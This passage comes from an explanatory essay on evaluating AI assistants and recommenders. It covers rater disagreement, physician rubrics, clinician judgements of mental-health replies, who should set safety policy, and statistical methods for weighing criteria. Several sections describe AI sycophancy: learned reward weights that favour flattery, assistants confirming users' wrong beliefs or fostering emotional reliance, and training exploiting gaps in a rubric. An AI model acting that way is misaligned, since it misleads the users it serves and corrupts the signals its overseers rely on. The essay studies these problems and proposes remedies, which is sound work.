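rating = average + effect of culture + effects of age, gender and ethnicity + rater's own tendency + item's own tendency + random error

Adding culture to demographics improved the predictions in six datasets. In a separate comparison without demographics, culture accounted for an average of about 5% of the lasting differences between raters. Most of these differences were therefore between people from the same cultural zone, so a panel with the right mix of countries can still leave out many opinions.

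Saakyan and colleagues nevertheless estimate that, without adequate cultural representation, about 10% of the items would pass as safe even though people from one part of the map would consider them unsafe. Language models did not reliably predict the ratings of people from different cultures. Models trained on the ratings were better at finding items that cultures disagree on, so a team with a small budget could use one to decide which items need a wider panel.

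### Rubrics written by physicians

Most users cannot tell whether medical advice is correct. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores answers against rubrics, which list points that an answer should or should not include. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with a similar design, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. An LLM, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria an answer meets.

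Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and good features can compensate for bad ones. Suppose a rubric offers 8, 7, 6 and 5 points for four pieces of useful advice and takes away 10 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that gives all four pieces of advice but also recommends the dangerous dose gets 16 points. A safe answer that gives only the first two gets 15 and ranks lower. *ClinConsensus* instead uses 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them, but a thorough answer with one dangerous error could still pass.

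Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so differences in strictness between physicians were not the main cause.

Missing information made more difference to how often physicians disagreed. They split in 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the medical evidence was uncertain. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit when the evidence is uncertain. Adding missing details, such as the patient's age and other medicines, might reduce disagreement, though these categories of uncertainty explained only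 3.4% of it.

Physicians disagreed in 25.8% of cases on criteria about emergency referrals, which is more often than average. Under the threshold rule, one possible reason is that two physicians can agree that chest pain has a 3% chance of being a heart attack but disagree about how many unnecessary hospital trips are worth one early diagnosis. The data are not enough to test this explanation, because physicians recorded only whether the answer met each criterion. Most cases also had only two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreements may be mistakes.

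More recent projects check the rubrics themselves. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians compared three to five AI-written notes about a patient's visit, chose the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric. The researchers tested whether an automated scorer using the rubric also ranked the best note above the worst. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but it is easy to meet because the clinicians had seen both notes before writing the rubric. It would be better to test whether the scorer can rank notes that the clinicians had not seen when they wrote it.

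OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, its successor to HealthBench, in April 2026. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, at least three physicians adjudicated every example. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the company's claim that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access. OpenAI designed the test and launched ChatGPT for Clinicians alongside it, so the claim needs independent confirmation. A model could also score higher than doctors on average and still make more of the rare errors that injure people.

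### Clinicians' judgements of replies to people in distress

For its October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI consulted more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, and outside experts reviewed the guides. Psychiatrists and psychologists then compared more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier models. The table shows how much less often the new model gave bad replies, by three measures. The figures for the automated test are calculated from the compliance rates OpenAI published.

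| Subject | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test, compared with earlier GPT-5 | OpenAI's estimate for real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the assistant | 42% | 94% | about 80% |

The clinicians saw the smallest improvement on every subject. The automated test may overstate the improvement, because it measures compliance with OpenAI's own guides, which the company also used to teach the model. The clinicians' verdicts are less directly tied to those guides. The comparison does not prove that the test is biased, since the columns use different conversations and earlier models. OpenAI gives only the relative change for the clinicians' verdicts, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% of replies to about 30%, or from 5% to about 3%.

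The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, and more of it if they approved most of the replies. At 74% agreement, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.48 if they approved half the replies but only 0.19 if they approved 80%.

In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide, self-harm and hallucinations than about those on attention disorders.

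Interviews helped explain the gaps between the psychiatrists' scores. One psychiatrist looked first for direct harm, another asked whether a reply would encourage the person to seek help, and the third emphasised cultural context and wanted the assistant to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The third psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 for respecting the limits of an assistant's role, including almost all of those that the first gave a 4. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

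These results show that qualified specialists can disagree on principle, but the reliability figures need careful interpretation. If one of three raters gives every reply the same score, reliability is about 0.5 even when the other two agree perfectly, and it is lower if that score is far from their average. The paper is also unclear about the harm scales, because it describes 5 as the best score on every quality but later interprets the third psychiatrist's high harm scores as signs of greater danger. If 5 did mean best, this psychiatrist saw little danger in the replies and mainly wanted clearer disclaimers. With only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, the study cannot show how common each outlook is.

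Although the psychiatrists answered separate questions about the severity and the likelihood of harm, their two scores were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.91. The threshold rule needs separate scores for the two, because a likely but minor harm and an unlikely death call for different decisions.

### Harms that build up over time

A single reply may look harmless to everyone and still contribute to harm. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study said that telling someone she is doing fine could feel supportive but delay her treatment for years. Emotional reliance on an assistant can also grow through conversations that are each unobjectionable. Return visits are one of the better behavioural measures for other purposes, but an evaluation based on them would count this reliance as success.

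Small risks also accumulate. If each conversation has an independent 0.1% chance of seriously harming a user, every conversation falls well below a 10% threshold. But over 300 conversations, the user's chance of harm is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. An evaluator therefore has to apply the rule to a period of use as well as to single replies.

OpenAI has developed "safety summaries" as part of its work on risks that become clear only over time. In internal tests of everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between replies with and without them. This suggests that the summaries do little to worsen chats for ordinary users, but the tests did not show whether they protect the few who are at risk. Researchers would have to follow vulnerable users for months and compare their outcomes to find out, with safeguards for anyone who gets worse.

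### Leaving the decision to the people affected

Who should decide what counts as unsafe is partly a moral question. One answer is that the people who will live with the consequences should decide. They know their own circumstances, and an adult may reasonably accept a risk to herself, for example when she seeks advice on climbing alone. They may also notice harms that others overlook, as DIVE's raters did with bias. Jafari and colleagues add that patients, carers and peer supporters have knowledge of mental health care that psychiatrists may lack.

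A user with a delusion may strongly approve of a reply that confirms it. Defenders of user judgement can answer that she should judge after she has recovered, or that former patients could judge for her. This works for harms that people survive and eventually recognise, but not for a fatal dose or for someone who never learns that a treatable illness went undiagnosed.

The position also has to include people other than the user. Once the former partner in the earlier example counts as affected, their interests are opposed to the user's. Asking both people does not settle whose interests should prevail, so the decision needs a rule that neither controls.

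### Leaving it to specialists

Specialists can recognise dangers that users and ordinary raters miss. If nine people approve of a dose and a pharmacist says it is lethal, her judgement should outweigh theirs.

Critics reply that specialists disagree, and that the choice of specialists can decide the result. A panel of psychiatrists who all want explicit disclaimers would fail many replies that another panel would pass. Jafari and colleagues warn that having the panel discuss each case until it agrees may produce conformity instead of a better answer. They suggest having specialists state their approach before they start, and sending the most disputed replies for further human review.

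A better approach is to give specialists the narrower task of estimating how likely a reply is to do harm and how severe the harm would be. Their training gives them no special authority over how many harmless answers an assistant should refuse in order to prevent one injury. In terms of the threshold rule, specialists are well placed to estimate p and to describe the consequences that F and M represent, but others should also help decide the relative weight of F and M.

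### Writing a policy for raters to apply

A company can instead write rules for what its assistant may say and have raters check outputs against them. Two users who ask the same question then get similar treatment, and outsiders can criticise the rules before anyone applies them. Written rules also protect unpopular speech from a panel that merely dislikes it.

However, rules leave gaps. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) gives the example of a ban on offensive language that does not specify whether a teacher may quote it. As in other rating tasks, raters may also make mistakes, such as judging the user's request instead of the assistant's reply, or they may have different values. When their values differ, people need to discuss whose values the policy should reflect.

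Oesterling and colleagues build a simple model of each rater from past labels to help tell these causes of disagreement apart. The model records which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in a text, and learns which of them lead the rater to label it "unsafe". In tests on LLM raters, the models predicted more than 80% of labels. A developer can use them to find a rule that raters apply differently, but would still have to ask the raters why. The list of concepts in a text also captures little of its context, which raters often disagree about.

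Clarifying a rule can require a choice between values. Deciding that a teacher may quote a slur, for example, means weighing education against offence. A policy can also omit a danger that nobody foresaw, just as OpenAI's launch tests did not cover sycophancy. Defenders of written policies can reply that the company should revise the text as problems come to light, which is easier than changing the unstated habits of hundreds of raters. This is a good reason to have a written policy, but it doesn't settle who should write the policy.

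### Letting a representative public set the policy

The fourth position gives that job to a representative sample of the public, because an assistant with millions of users affects people who never agreed to its developer's values. Members of the sample could hear from specialists and affected groups, discuss the options, and write or approve the rules, which trained raters would apply.

A majority may care too little about harms that fall on a minority. Suppose 4% of the public belong to a religious group, and 80% of them object to a joke about it, compared with 10% of everyone else. Only 13% of a representative sample would object. Instead of voting on each joke, the public could adopt a general rule, for example that a joke fails if most of the people it targets consider it degrading. People might support such a rule because they could be the targets next time. If they do not support it,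 the minority needs protections that a majority cannot remove, such as those in anti-discrimination law.

It is also unclear which public should decide about an assistant that people use worldwide. A single global policy would impose some countries' values on others, while separate national policies could let a government or majority suppress information that people need. Quotas for age, gender and country would not guarantee a fair range of opinions, because these characteristics explain little of the variation between raters. Selecting people at random within each country would be better, as long as those who accept the invitation do not differ too much from those who decline.

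### Questions of fact and questions of value

Much of the dispute between the four positions comes from asking one group to answer several different questions. Whether a dose will injure an adult is a factual question, and specialists should answer it from evidence about patients because the answer does not depend on how many people find the dose acceptable. Whether a joke is acceptable is mainly a question of value. A comedian may know better than others what an audience will laugh at, but that does not give him authority over what an assistant should say.

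| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Will this dose injure an adult? | Specialists, using clinical evidence |
| Does this joke degrade the people it is about? | People from the group concerned |
| Should an assistant tell such jokes at all? | A representative public, within limits that protect minorities |
| How many needless refusals are worth one prevented injury? | A representative public, after hearing from specialists and people at risk |
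| Does this reply break the written rule? | Trained raters, with specialists for technical points |

Many safety decisions depend on both the likely consequences and which risks are acceptable. When someone hints at suicide, clinicians can estimate how likely a reply is to raise the risk of an attempt, and people who have been suicidal can describe what it is like to receive a helpline number instead of a conversation. The public or its representatives can then decide how to weigh harmful replies against needless refusals to talk, and the written policy can state the resulting threshold for raters to apply. If a developer collects only votes of "safe" or "unsafe", nobody can tell whether people who disagree expect different consequences or would accept different risks.

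## Ways to weigh criteria that conflict

Even when the right people answer each question, they can prefer different systems. Specialists may prefer the old version of an assistant while its users prefer the new one, and the developer can release only one of them. Several methods can help her choose, but each relies on an assumption that may be false. Some conflicts disappear once she looks into their cause.

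### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two criteria can rank two systems differently because they measure different qualities, because they cover different outputs, or by chance. Chance is the easiest to check. For each criterion, the evaluator divides the difference between the systems' scores by the standard error of that difference. If the result is below about 2 for either criterion, that criterion has not shown a clear difference, so there may be no conflict to resolve.

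An evaluator can learn more from the same number of judgements by having people judge both systems on the same inputs. Some sentences are hard for any translation program, so a system that happens to get more of them looks worse than it is. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured this effect on six sets of machine translations that people had scored. Testing two systems on different inputs raised the variance of the difference between them by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset. The evaluator would need to increase the number of judgements by the same percentage to make up for it.

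People who agree can still produce conflicting overall results if they rate different mixes of requests. In the invented example below, users and specialists compare a new version of an assistant with the old one. Everyday requests make up 90% of the users' ratings but only half of the specialists'.

| New version's approval minus the old version's | Everyday requests | Health questions | All ratings |
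|---|---|---|---|
| Users | +5 points | −15 points | +3 points |
| Specialists | +5 points | −15 points | −5 points |

The two groups agree about each kind of request, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give health questions, not whether to trust users or specialists.

For a recommender, the team can use its logs to reconstruct the list that each past user would have seen under each version. Schultzberg and Ottens suggest testing the method by reconstructing the lists from the version that was live at the time and comparing them with what users saw. The team then measures how many lists differ between the versions, and by how much. If the two versions give identical results for 98 searches in 100, the whole disagreement comes from the other two searches. If the new version changes only lists that had already led to a click, its success rate cannot rise, however good the new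 lists are.

If neither chance nor coverage explains the conflict, the evaluator should read some of the outputs. She could randomly sample 50 that users clicked on but raters rejected, and 50 that raters approved but users ignored. If 35 of the first 50 have misleading titles, the clicks mostly measured curiosity. Readers tend to find the explanation they expect, so two people should do this separately, without knowing which criterion favoured which output. They should also read some outputs on which the criteria agree, in case both criteria make the same mistake.

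### Adding the criteria together

When the criteria measure different things that all matter, the developer can combine them in a weighted sum, as Trattner and Jannach did with their similarity scores. Many recommenders rank items this way, and Kuaishou's questionnaire-trained ranking also depends on such weights. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites leaked TikTok documents that describe a sum of predicted likes, comments, plays and playing time. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Internal evidence later linked the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content.

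Milli and colleagues work out how the weight on a behaviour should depend on three of its properties:

- Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a user is to take the action on an item she values more than on one she values less.
- Variance measures the random error in the platform's prediction of the behaviour, which tends to be larger when there is little past data.
- Strategy-robustness is how much it costs the people who produce content to provoke the behaviour artificially, for example with a clickbait title.

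In their model, a platform ranks two items for one user, who benefits if the one she values more comes first. If the prediction errors for different behaviours are independent, the best weights are:

weight ∝ value-faithfulness / variance

Suppose a user is 30 percentage points more likely to like the better item than the worse one, but only 10 points more likely to click on it. The platform's predictions have a standard deviation of 30 points for likes and 10 points for clicks. The formula gives 0.3 / 0.09 = 3.3 for likes and 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 for clicks, so clicks get three times the weight, although likes are the better signal of quality.

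| Weights, likes to clicks | Chance that the better item comes first |
|---|---|
| Likes only | 76% |
| Clicks only | 76% |
| 3 to 1, by value-faithfulness alone | 78% |
| 1 to 1 | 81% |
| 1 to 3, by the formula | 84% |

In this model, the best weights for users don't depend on how easily producers can manipulate a behaviour, because both producers put the same effort into manipulation and neither gains an advantage. That effort is still wasted, so the best weights for producers favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate. The result for users assumes that both producers face the same costs and that their efforts leave the value of the items unchanged. If only one producer is willing to write misleading titles, giving weight to easily manipulated clicks could put the worse item first.

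Milli and colleagues tested their formula on about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. For each month of 2017, they ranked the most-viewed addresses by six kinds of reaction, with weights estimated from the previous month. They assumed that a "love" reaction was worth one unit of value, and that each other reaction was worth its correlation with "love". The formula's weights yielded more total value than weights based on value-faithfulness alone, and more than Facebook's own five-to-one weights. The highest-ranked addresses also included less misinformation and came from better-quality sites.

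The researchers defined value from the reactions, so the gain in value shows only that the formula recovers that quantity. People can also love a post because it flatters their opinions. The results for misinformation and site quality are better evidence because those measures came from fact-checkers and experts. However, no users saw the new rankings, so the test cannot show how users or producers would have responded.

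A developer who uses a weighted sum assumes that enough of one quality can always make up for a lack of another. The sum also depends on the units, so if one criterion runs from 1 to 5 and another counts seconds of watch time, the seconds will dominate unless the developer rescales them. If two criteria record nearly the same thing, such as clicks and page views, the sum can count it twice.

### Correcting a cheap score with a human sample

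Sometimes the evaluator doesn't want to balance two criteria, because she trusts one of them and can afford the other. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of predictions. To compare systems, an evaluator would:

1. Score all of each system's outputs with the proxy and take the average.
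2. Have people judge a random sample of each system's outputs.
3. Subtract the proxy score from the human score for each judged output, and average the differences.
4. Add this average difference to the average from step 1.

In this invented case, the correction reverses the order of two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average proxy score, all outputs | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Average human score minus proxy score, sample | −0.06 | +0.01 |
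| Corrected score | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The sample size determines whether she should believe the new order. Suppose the differences in step 3 have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the proxy has scored so many outputs that its averages contain almost no random error. With 2,500 judged outputs per system, each correction has a standard error of 0.4 / √2,500 = 0.008, and the gap between the corrected scores has a standard error of √(0.008² + 0.008²) = 0.011. B's lead of 0.03 is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 400 judged outputs per system, the standard error of the gap is 0.028, and a lead of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

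An evaluator should do this calculation before paying for judgements. She would need about 2,800 judged outputs per system for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.03. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating sample size and warns that treating predictions as human labels makes the planned sample too small.

The proxy reduces the number of human judgements she needs, but not always by much. If the human judgements in the example are yes-or-no answers, their standard deviation is about 0.48. Without the proxy, she would need about 3,600 judgements per system to get the same precision as 2,500 judgements with it.

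An inaccurate proxy can make the result less precise than the human sample alone. To address this, *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the proxy's scores by a number, λ, in both parts of the calculation. Setting λ to 0 ignores the proxy, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary correction. Gao and colleagues show that, with the best λ and a very large set of proxy scores, the share of human judgements saved is roughly the square of the correlation between human and proxy score differences. Each difference is between the two systems' scores on the same input. With a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator needs about 25% fewer human judgements, and with 0.8, about 64% fewer.

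The best proxy for a correction may not be the one that ranks whole systems most accurately. On the translation data, ranking the automatic measures by how many judgements they saved produced a very different order from ranking them by system-level agreement. Agreement on individual outputs was a better guide to how many judgements a measure would save.

Gao and colleagues also tested the correction by repeatedly drawing 20 to 200 translations with human scores and 800 without. They calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true difference between two systems 95% of the time. Intervals based only on an LLM's scores contained it about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. In separate simulations with small samples, however, the standard significance test too often found differences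 that did not exist. Another test, which randomly swaps the two systems' scores, was more reliable but less likely to detect real differences.

The method works only if the judged outputs are representative of the rest. If people judge only the outputs that were hard for the proxy to score, the correction will be wrong for the others. Each system also needs its own sample, since the proxy overrated A and slightly underrated B. An old correction may no longer apply if developers have since trained a system on the proxy, because of Goodhart's law. The method also treats the human judgements as correct, so if the raters prefer flattery, the correction will favour the more flattering system.

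*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) starts instead from an LLM judge's error rates. The simplest version of this idea uses the formula:

true share good = (share approved − share of bad outputs approved) / (share of good outputs approved − share of bad outputs approved)

Suppose a judge is known to approve 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, and it approves 62% of a system's answers. The true share of good answers is then (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 60%. But if this system's bad answers are unusually persuasive and the judge approves 30% of them, the true share is 53%. The paper's method can account for this by using different error rates for different kinds of output.

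### Checking a short-term measure against a later outcome

A developer may care about an outcome that takes months to observe, such as whether people still find an assistant useful next year. She can use a surrogate, a short-term measure that predicts the later outcome, only if people with the same short-term result do equally well later, on average, whether they had the new version or the old one. This strict condition requires the change to affect the later outcome only through the short-term measure.

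Suppose past data show that 60% of satisfied users return after six months and 40% of dissatisfied users do. A new version raises the share of satisfied users from 70% to 80%.

| | Satisfied | Satisfied users who return | Dissatisfied users who return | All users who return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 70% | 60% | 40% | 54% |
| New version, if the condition holds | 80% | 60% | 40% | 56% |
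| New version, if it satisfies people with flattery | 80% | 50% | 40% | 48% |

In the last row, satisfaction still predicts which users will return, but it gives the wrong prediction about the new version. A correlation across users is therefore not enough to validate a surrogate. Loyal users may give higher ratings and return more often, even if raising a user's rating would not make that user more likely to return.

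A better test is to compare the change in the short-term measure with the change in the later outcome in each of many past experiments. If the two usually move together, the short-term measure is probably a safe surrogate for similar changes to the system. It may still fail for a new kind of change, such as a first attempt to train directly on satisfaction ratings. The team can guard against this by keeping a small random group of users on the old version for several months after each launch.

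In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) scored eleven recommenders on stored ratings, then let each recommend items to simulated users over many rounds in six environments. In one environment, users came to like topics they saw often but grew bored if a topic appeared too many times in a short period. The scores on stored ratings correlated with the ratings that users later gave the recommended items, but beyond a certain point, large improvements in score brought only small improvements in those ratings. The ranking of the recommenders also changed with the amount of initial data.

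This fits Hidasi and Czapp's warning about small differences in score. The results are probably too favourable to stored ratings, because Krauth and colleagues drew the initial ratings at random, which avoids the exposure bias in real logs. The later ratings came from simulated users, so they cannot show how real people's satisfaction or habits would change over a year.

### Using a criterion as a limit

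When a failure is so serious that no gain elsewhere should make up for it, the developer can set a limit on that criterion and reject any version that breaks it. Schultzberg and Ottens call this a necessary criterion. For example, a search system for music and podcasts could not be a success if it returned only music for every search. Schultzberg and Ottens also suggest having people compile a list of searches that each have one obviously right result, which every new version must rank highly. The team should first check that the current version passes. Large technology companies report that only 10% to 20% of their ideas succeed, so rejecting bad ones early saves a lot of testing.

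The following invented example compares a limit with a weighted sum. Three versions of an assistant differ in their approval rates and in how many harmful replies they give in a test of 1,000 difficult conversations. The weighted score is the approval rate minus a weight times the number of harmful replies.

| Version | Approval | Harmful replies | Score, weight 0.3 | Score, weight 0.6 | Score, weight 1 | At most 5 harmful replies? |
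|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 4 | 78.8 | 77.6 | 76 | Yes |
| B | 84% | 12 | 80.4 | 76.8 | 72 | No |
| C | 78% | 1 | 77.7 | 77.4 | 77 | Yes |

With a weight of 0.3, B wins despite having three times as many harmful replies as A. A wins with a weight of 0.6, and C wins with a weight of 1. A limit of five harmful replies excludes B, and A then wins on approval. The limit prevents high approval from outweighing a safety problem, which can happen with a weighted sum unless the weight is high enough.

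But a limit doesn't count differences between versions on the same side of it. C gains nothing from having fewer harmful replies than A, and the developer would have to reject a version with six even if it were far better in every other way. The developer also has to choose the limit. For safety, that choice depends on how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm, as in the threshold rule for single outputs.

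Chance affects the result more when a version's true rate of harmful replies is close to the limit. If a version fails by giving six or more harmful replies in 1,000 difficult conversations, one that averages four would fail about 21% of the time, and one that averages eight would pass about 19% of the time. A larger test makes both errors less likely. The developer can also require strong evidence that the true rate is below the limit, which lets fewer dangerous versions through but rejects more good ones.

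Too many limits can block every release. If a good version faces 20 independent tests and each wrongly fails it 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Limits are therefore best for a few serious failures that the team can measure reliably. A weighted sum suits qualities such as novelty and ease of use, where a small loss is acceptable in return for a large enough gain.

### Making the weights visible

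Developers often learn weights from preference data instead of choosing them by hand. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, found that the learned weights can contradict the developers' stated aims. With an LLM's help, they turned Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, into a rubric of 329 items, each covering one behaviour. They used 89 of these in their experiments, mainly those on which the answers differed enough to be informative.

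They then had three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, score a set of answers on these items. Each model was also given the constitution and ranked the same answers by how well they followed it. For each model, the researchers found the weighted sum of item scores that best predicted its rankings, and used that sum as the reward.

Scoring sycophancy took an extra step, because praise for a user's poem may be sincere. The grader compared the original answer with a new answer to the same request, from which the user's opinion had been removed. If the original was closer to what the user wanted to hear, the grader gave it a higher sycophancy score.

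The constitution discourages sycophancy, but Gemma's reward gave it a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A standard reward model gives only a total score, so a developer who trained an assistant on Gemma's preferences in the usual way might not have noticed that those preferences rewarded sycophancy.

The positive weight on sycophancy does not prove that Gemma preferred flattery for its own sake. Each weight describes the effect of one item when the other 88 stay the same, and the researchers estimated all 89 from about 800 rankings per model. If sycophantic answers also tended to be better in some way that the rubric missed, the weight on sycophancy could reflect that difference. An unexpected sign is therefore a reason to read the answers that were ranked.

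Gaebler and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they subtracted a penalty for sycophancy from the reward, picked the highest-scoring answer to each request, and trained the model on those answers. They then asked the trained models to rate the same piece of writing for a user who said she liked it and for a user who said she disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also shrank for written arguments, although the training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because of errors in the sycophancy scores.

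The other remedy was to constrain the signs of the weights. Desirable behaviours could not have negative weights, and undesirable ones could not have positive weights, except for two items on political argument. This ruled out rewarding sycophancy, but the results were qualitatively similar when the researchers repeated their experiments with the constrained weights. A constrained weight can still be zero, and a zero weight doesn't discourage sycophancy. In both sets of experiments, the main reductions came from the added penalty.

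The sign constraints also made little difference in a test of gender bias, in which the researchers altered preference data to favour stereotypical job recommendations. Standard reward models passed much of this bias on to the assistants trained with them. Rubric-based rewards passed on much less, with or without the constraints, because no item in the rubric recorded which gender a recommendation favoured. The constraints are an easy way to guard against weights with the wrong sign, but there is little evidence that they improve an assistant's behaviour by themselves.

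The researchers also tried an infinite weight, which means choosing the answers that do best on one criterion and using the rest of the reward only to break ties. In the example of the three assistants, an infinite weight on harmful replies would select C, however low its approval. A limit of five harmful replies is less extreme, because the choice between A and C can still depend on approval.

Visible weights leave two problems. First, a rubric cannot control a behaviour it omits, and training may increase that behaviour if it raises the model's score on the listed items. Gaebler and colleagues chose from a fixed set of answers, so their models had less opportunity to exploit such gaps than they would in reinforcement learning. Second, making the weights visible doesn't settle what they should be. Raising the weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful but also more harmful, and someone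 still has to decide how much harm to accept for more helpfulness.

### A decision about a film recommender

Suppose a streaming service wants its home page to offer films that subscribers will be glad they watched. Subscribers can judge this, so the service gives their answers the most weight. The day after a film, it asks a random sample of viewers whether the film was worth their time. A model predicts how the other viewers would answer, and the service uses the real answers to correct the predictions. The figures in the table are invented.

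| Criterion | Role | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films that viewers call worth their time, corrected | Leads | 62% | 65% |
| Daily watch time per subscriber | Checks | 60 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Subscribers who stay for six months | Checks | 81% | Not yet known |
| Adult films shown on children's profiles | Blocks | None | None |

If the three-point lead has a standard error of one point, it is unlikely to be due to chance. The team also confirms that similar shares of viewers answered the question under both versions, because a change in who responds could produce the same lead.

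The viewers' judgement still stands despite the fall in watch time, but the team should find out what caused the fall. If most of the lost minutes came from films that people used to start and abandon, the fall is a good sign. But if many subscribers could no longer find the next episode of a series, the team should fix that before the launch.

The team then releases the new version to 95% of subscribers and keeps a random 5% on the old one for six months. If a significantly larger share of the 5% stay subscribed, the viewers' next-day answers were a poor surrogate for retention in this case, and the service should reconsider the change. A single adult film on a child's profile would block the launch, however much other viewers liked their recommendations.

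### A decision about a medicines assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain has an assistant that answers patients' questions about their prescriptions. Patients can tell whether an answer was clear, but usually not whether the dose was right, so pharmacists' judgements of the answers to a random sample of real questions take priority. The chain also sets a limit of two dangerous errors per 1,000 difficult questions, and requires 95% confidence that the true rate is below it.

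| Criterion | Role | Old version | New version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that pharmacists judge correct and complete | Leads | 86% | 91% | 90% |
| Patients who say the answer helped | Checks | 82% | 76% | 81% |
| Harmless questions referred to a pharmacist | Checks | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Dangerous errors in 3,000 difficult questions | Blocks | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The new version gives more correct answers, but it made nine dangerous errors. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 5.2 per 1,000, so the limit blocks the release. The pharmacists find that seven of the nine answers concern children's doses, and the developers make the assistant refer such questions to a pharmacist. The developers also learn from patients' complaints that many people could not find the dose in a long answer, so they move the dose to the first line.

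They test the revised version on 3,000 fresh questions, because good results on the old ones might show only that they had fixed those particular errors. The revised version makes one dangerous error, so the upper bound falls to 1.6 per 1,000 and the version passes. It now refers more harmless questions to a pharmacist, so the company has to ask patients and staff whether the extra waiting is acceptable. If they agree, the company can release the revised version.

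Patients' approval of the new version is still a point below that of the old one. If the remaining complaints come from people who wanted the assistant to confirm a wrong dose, the company should release the new version anyway.
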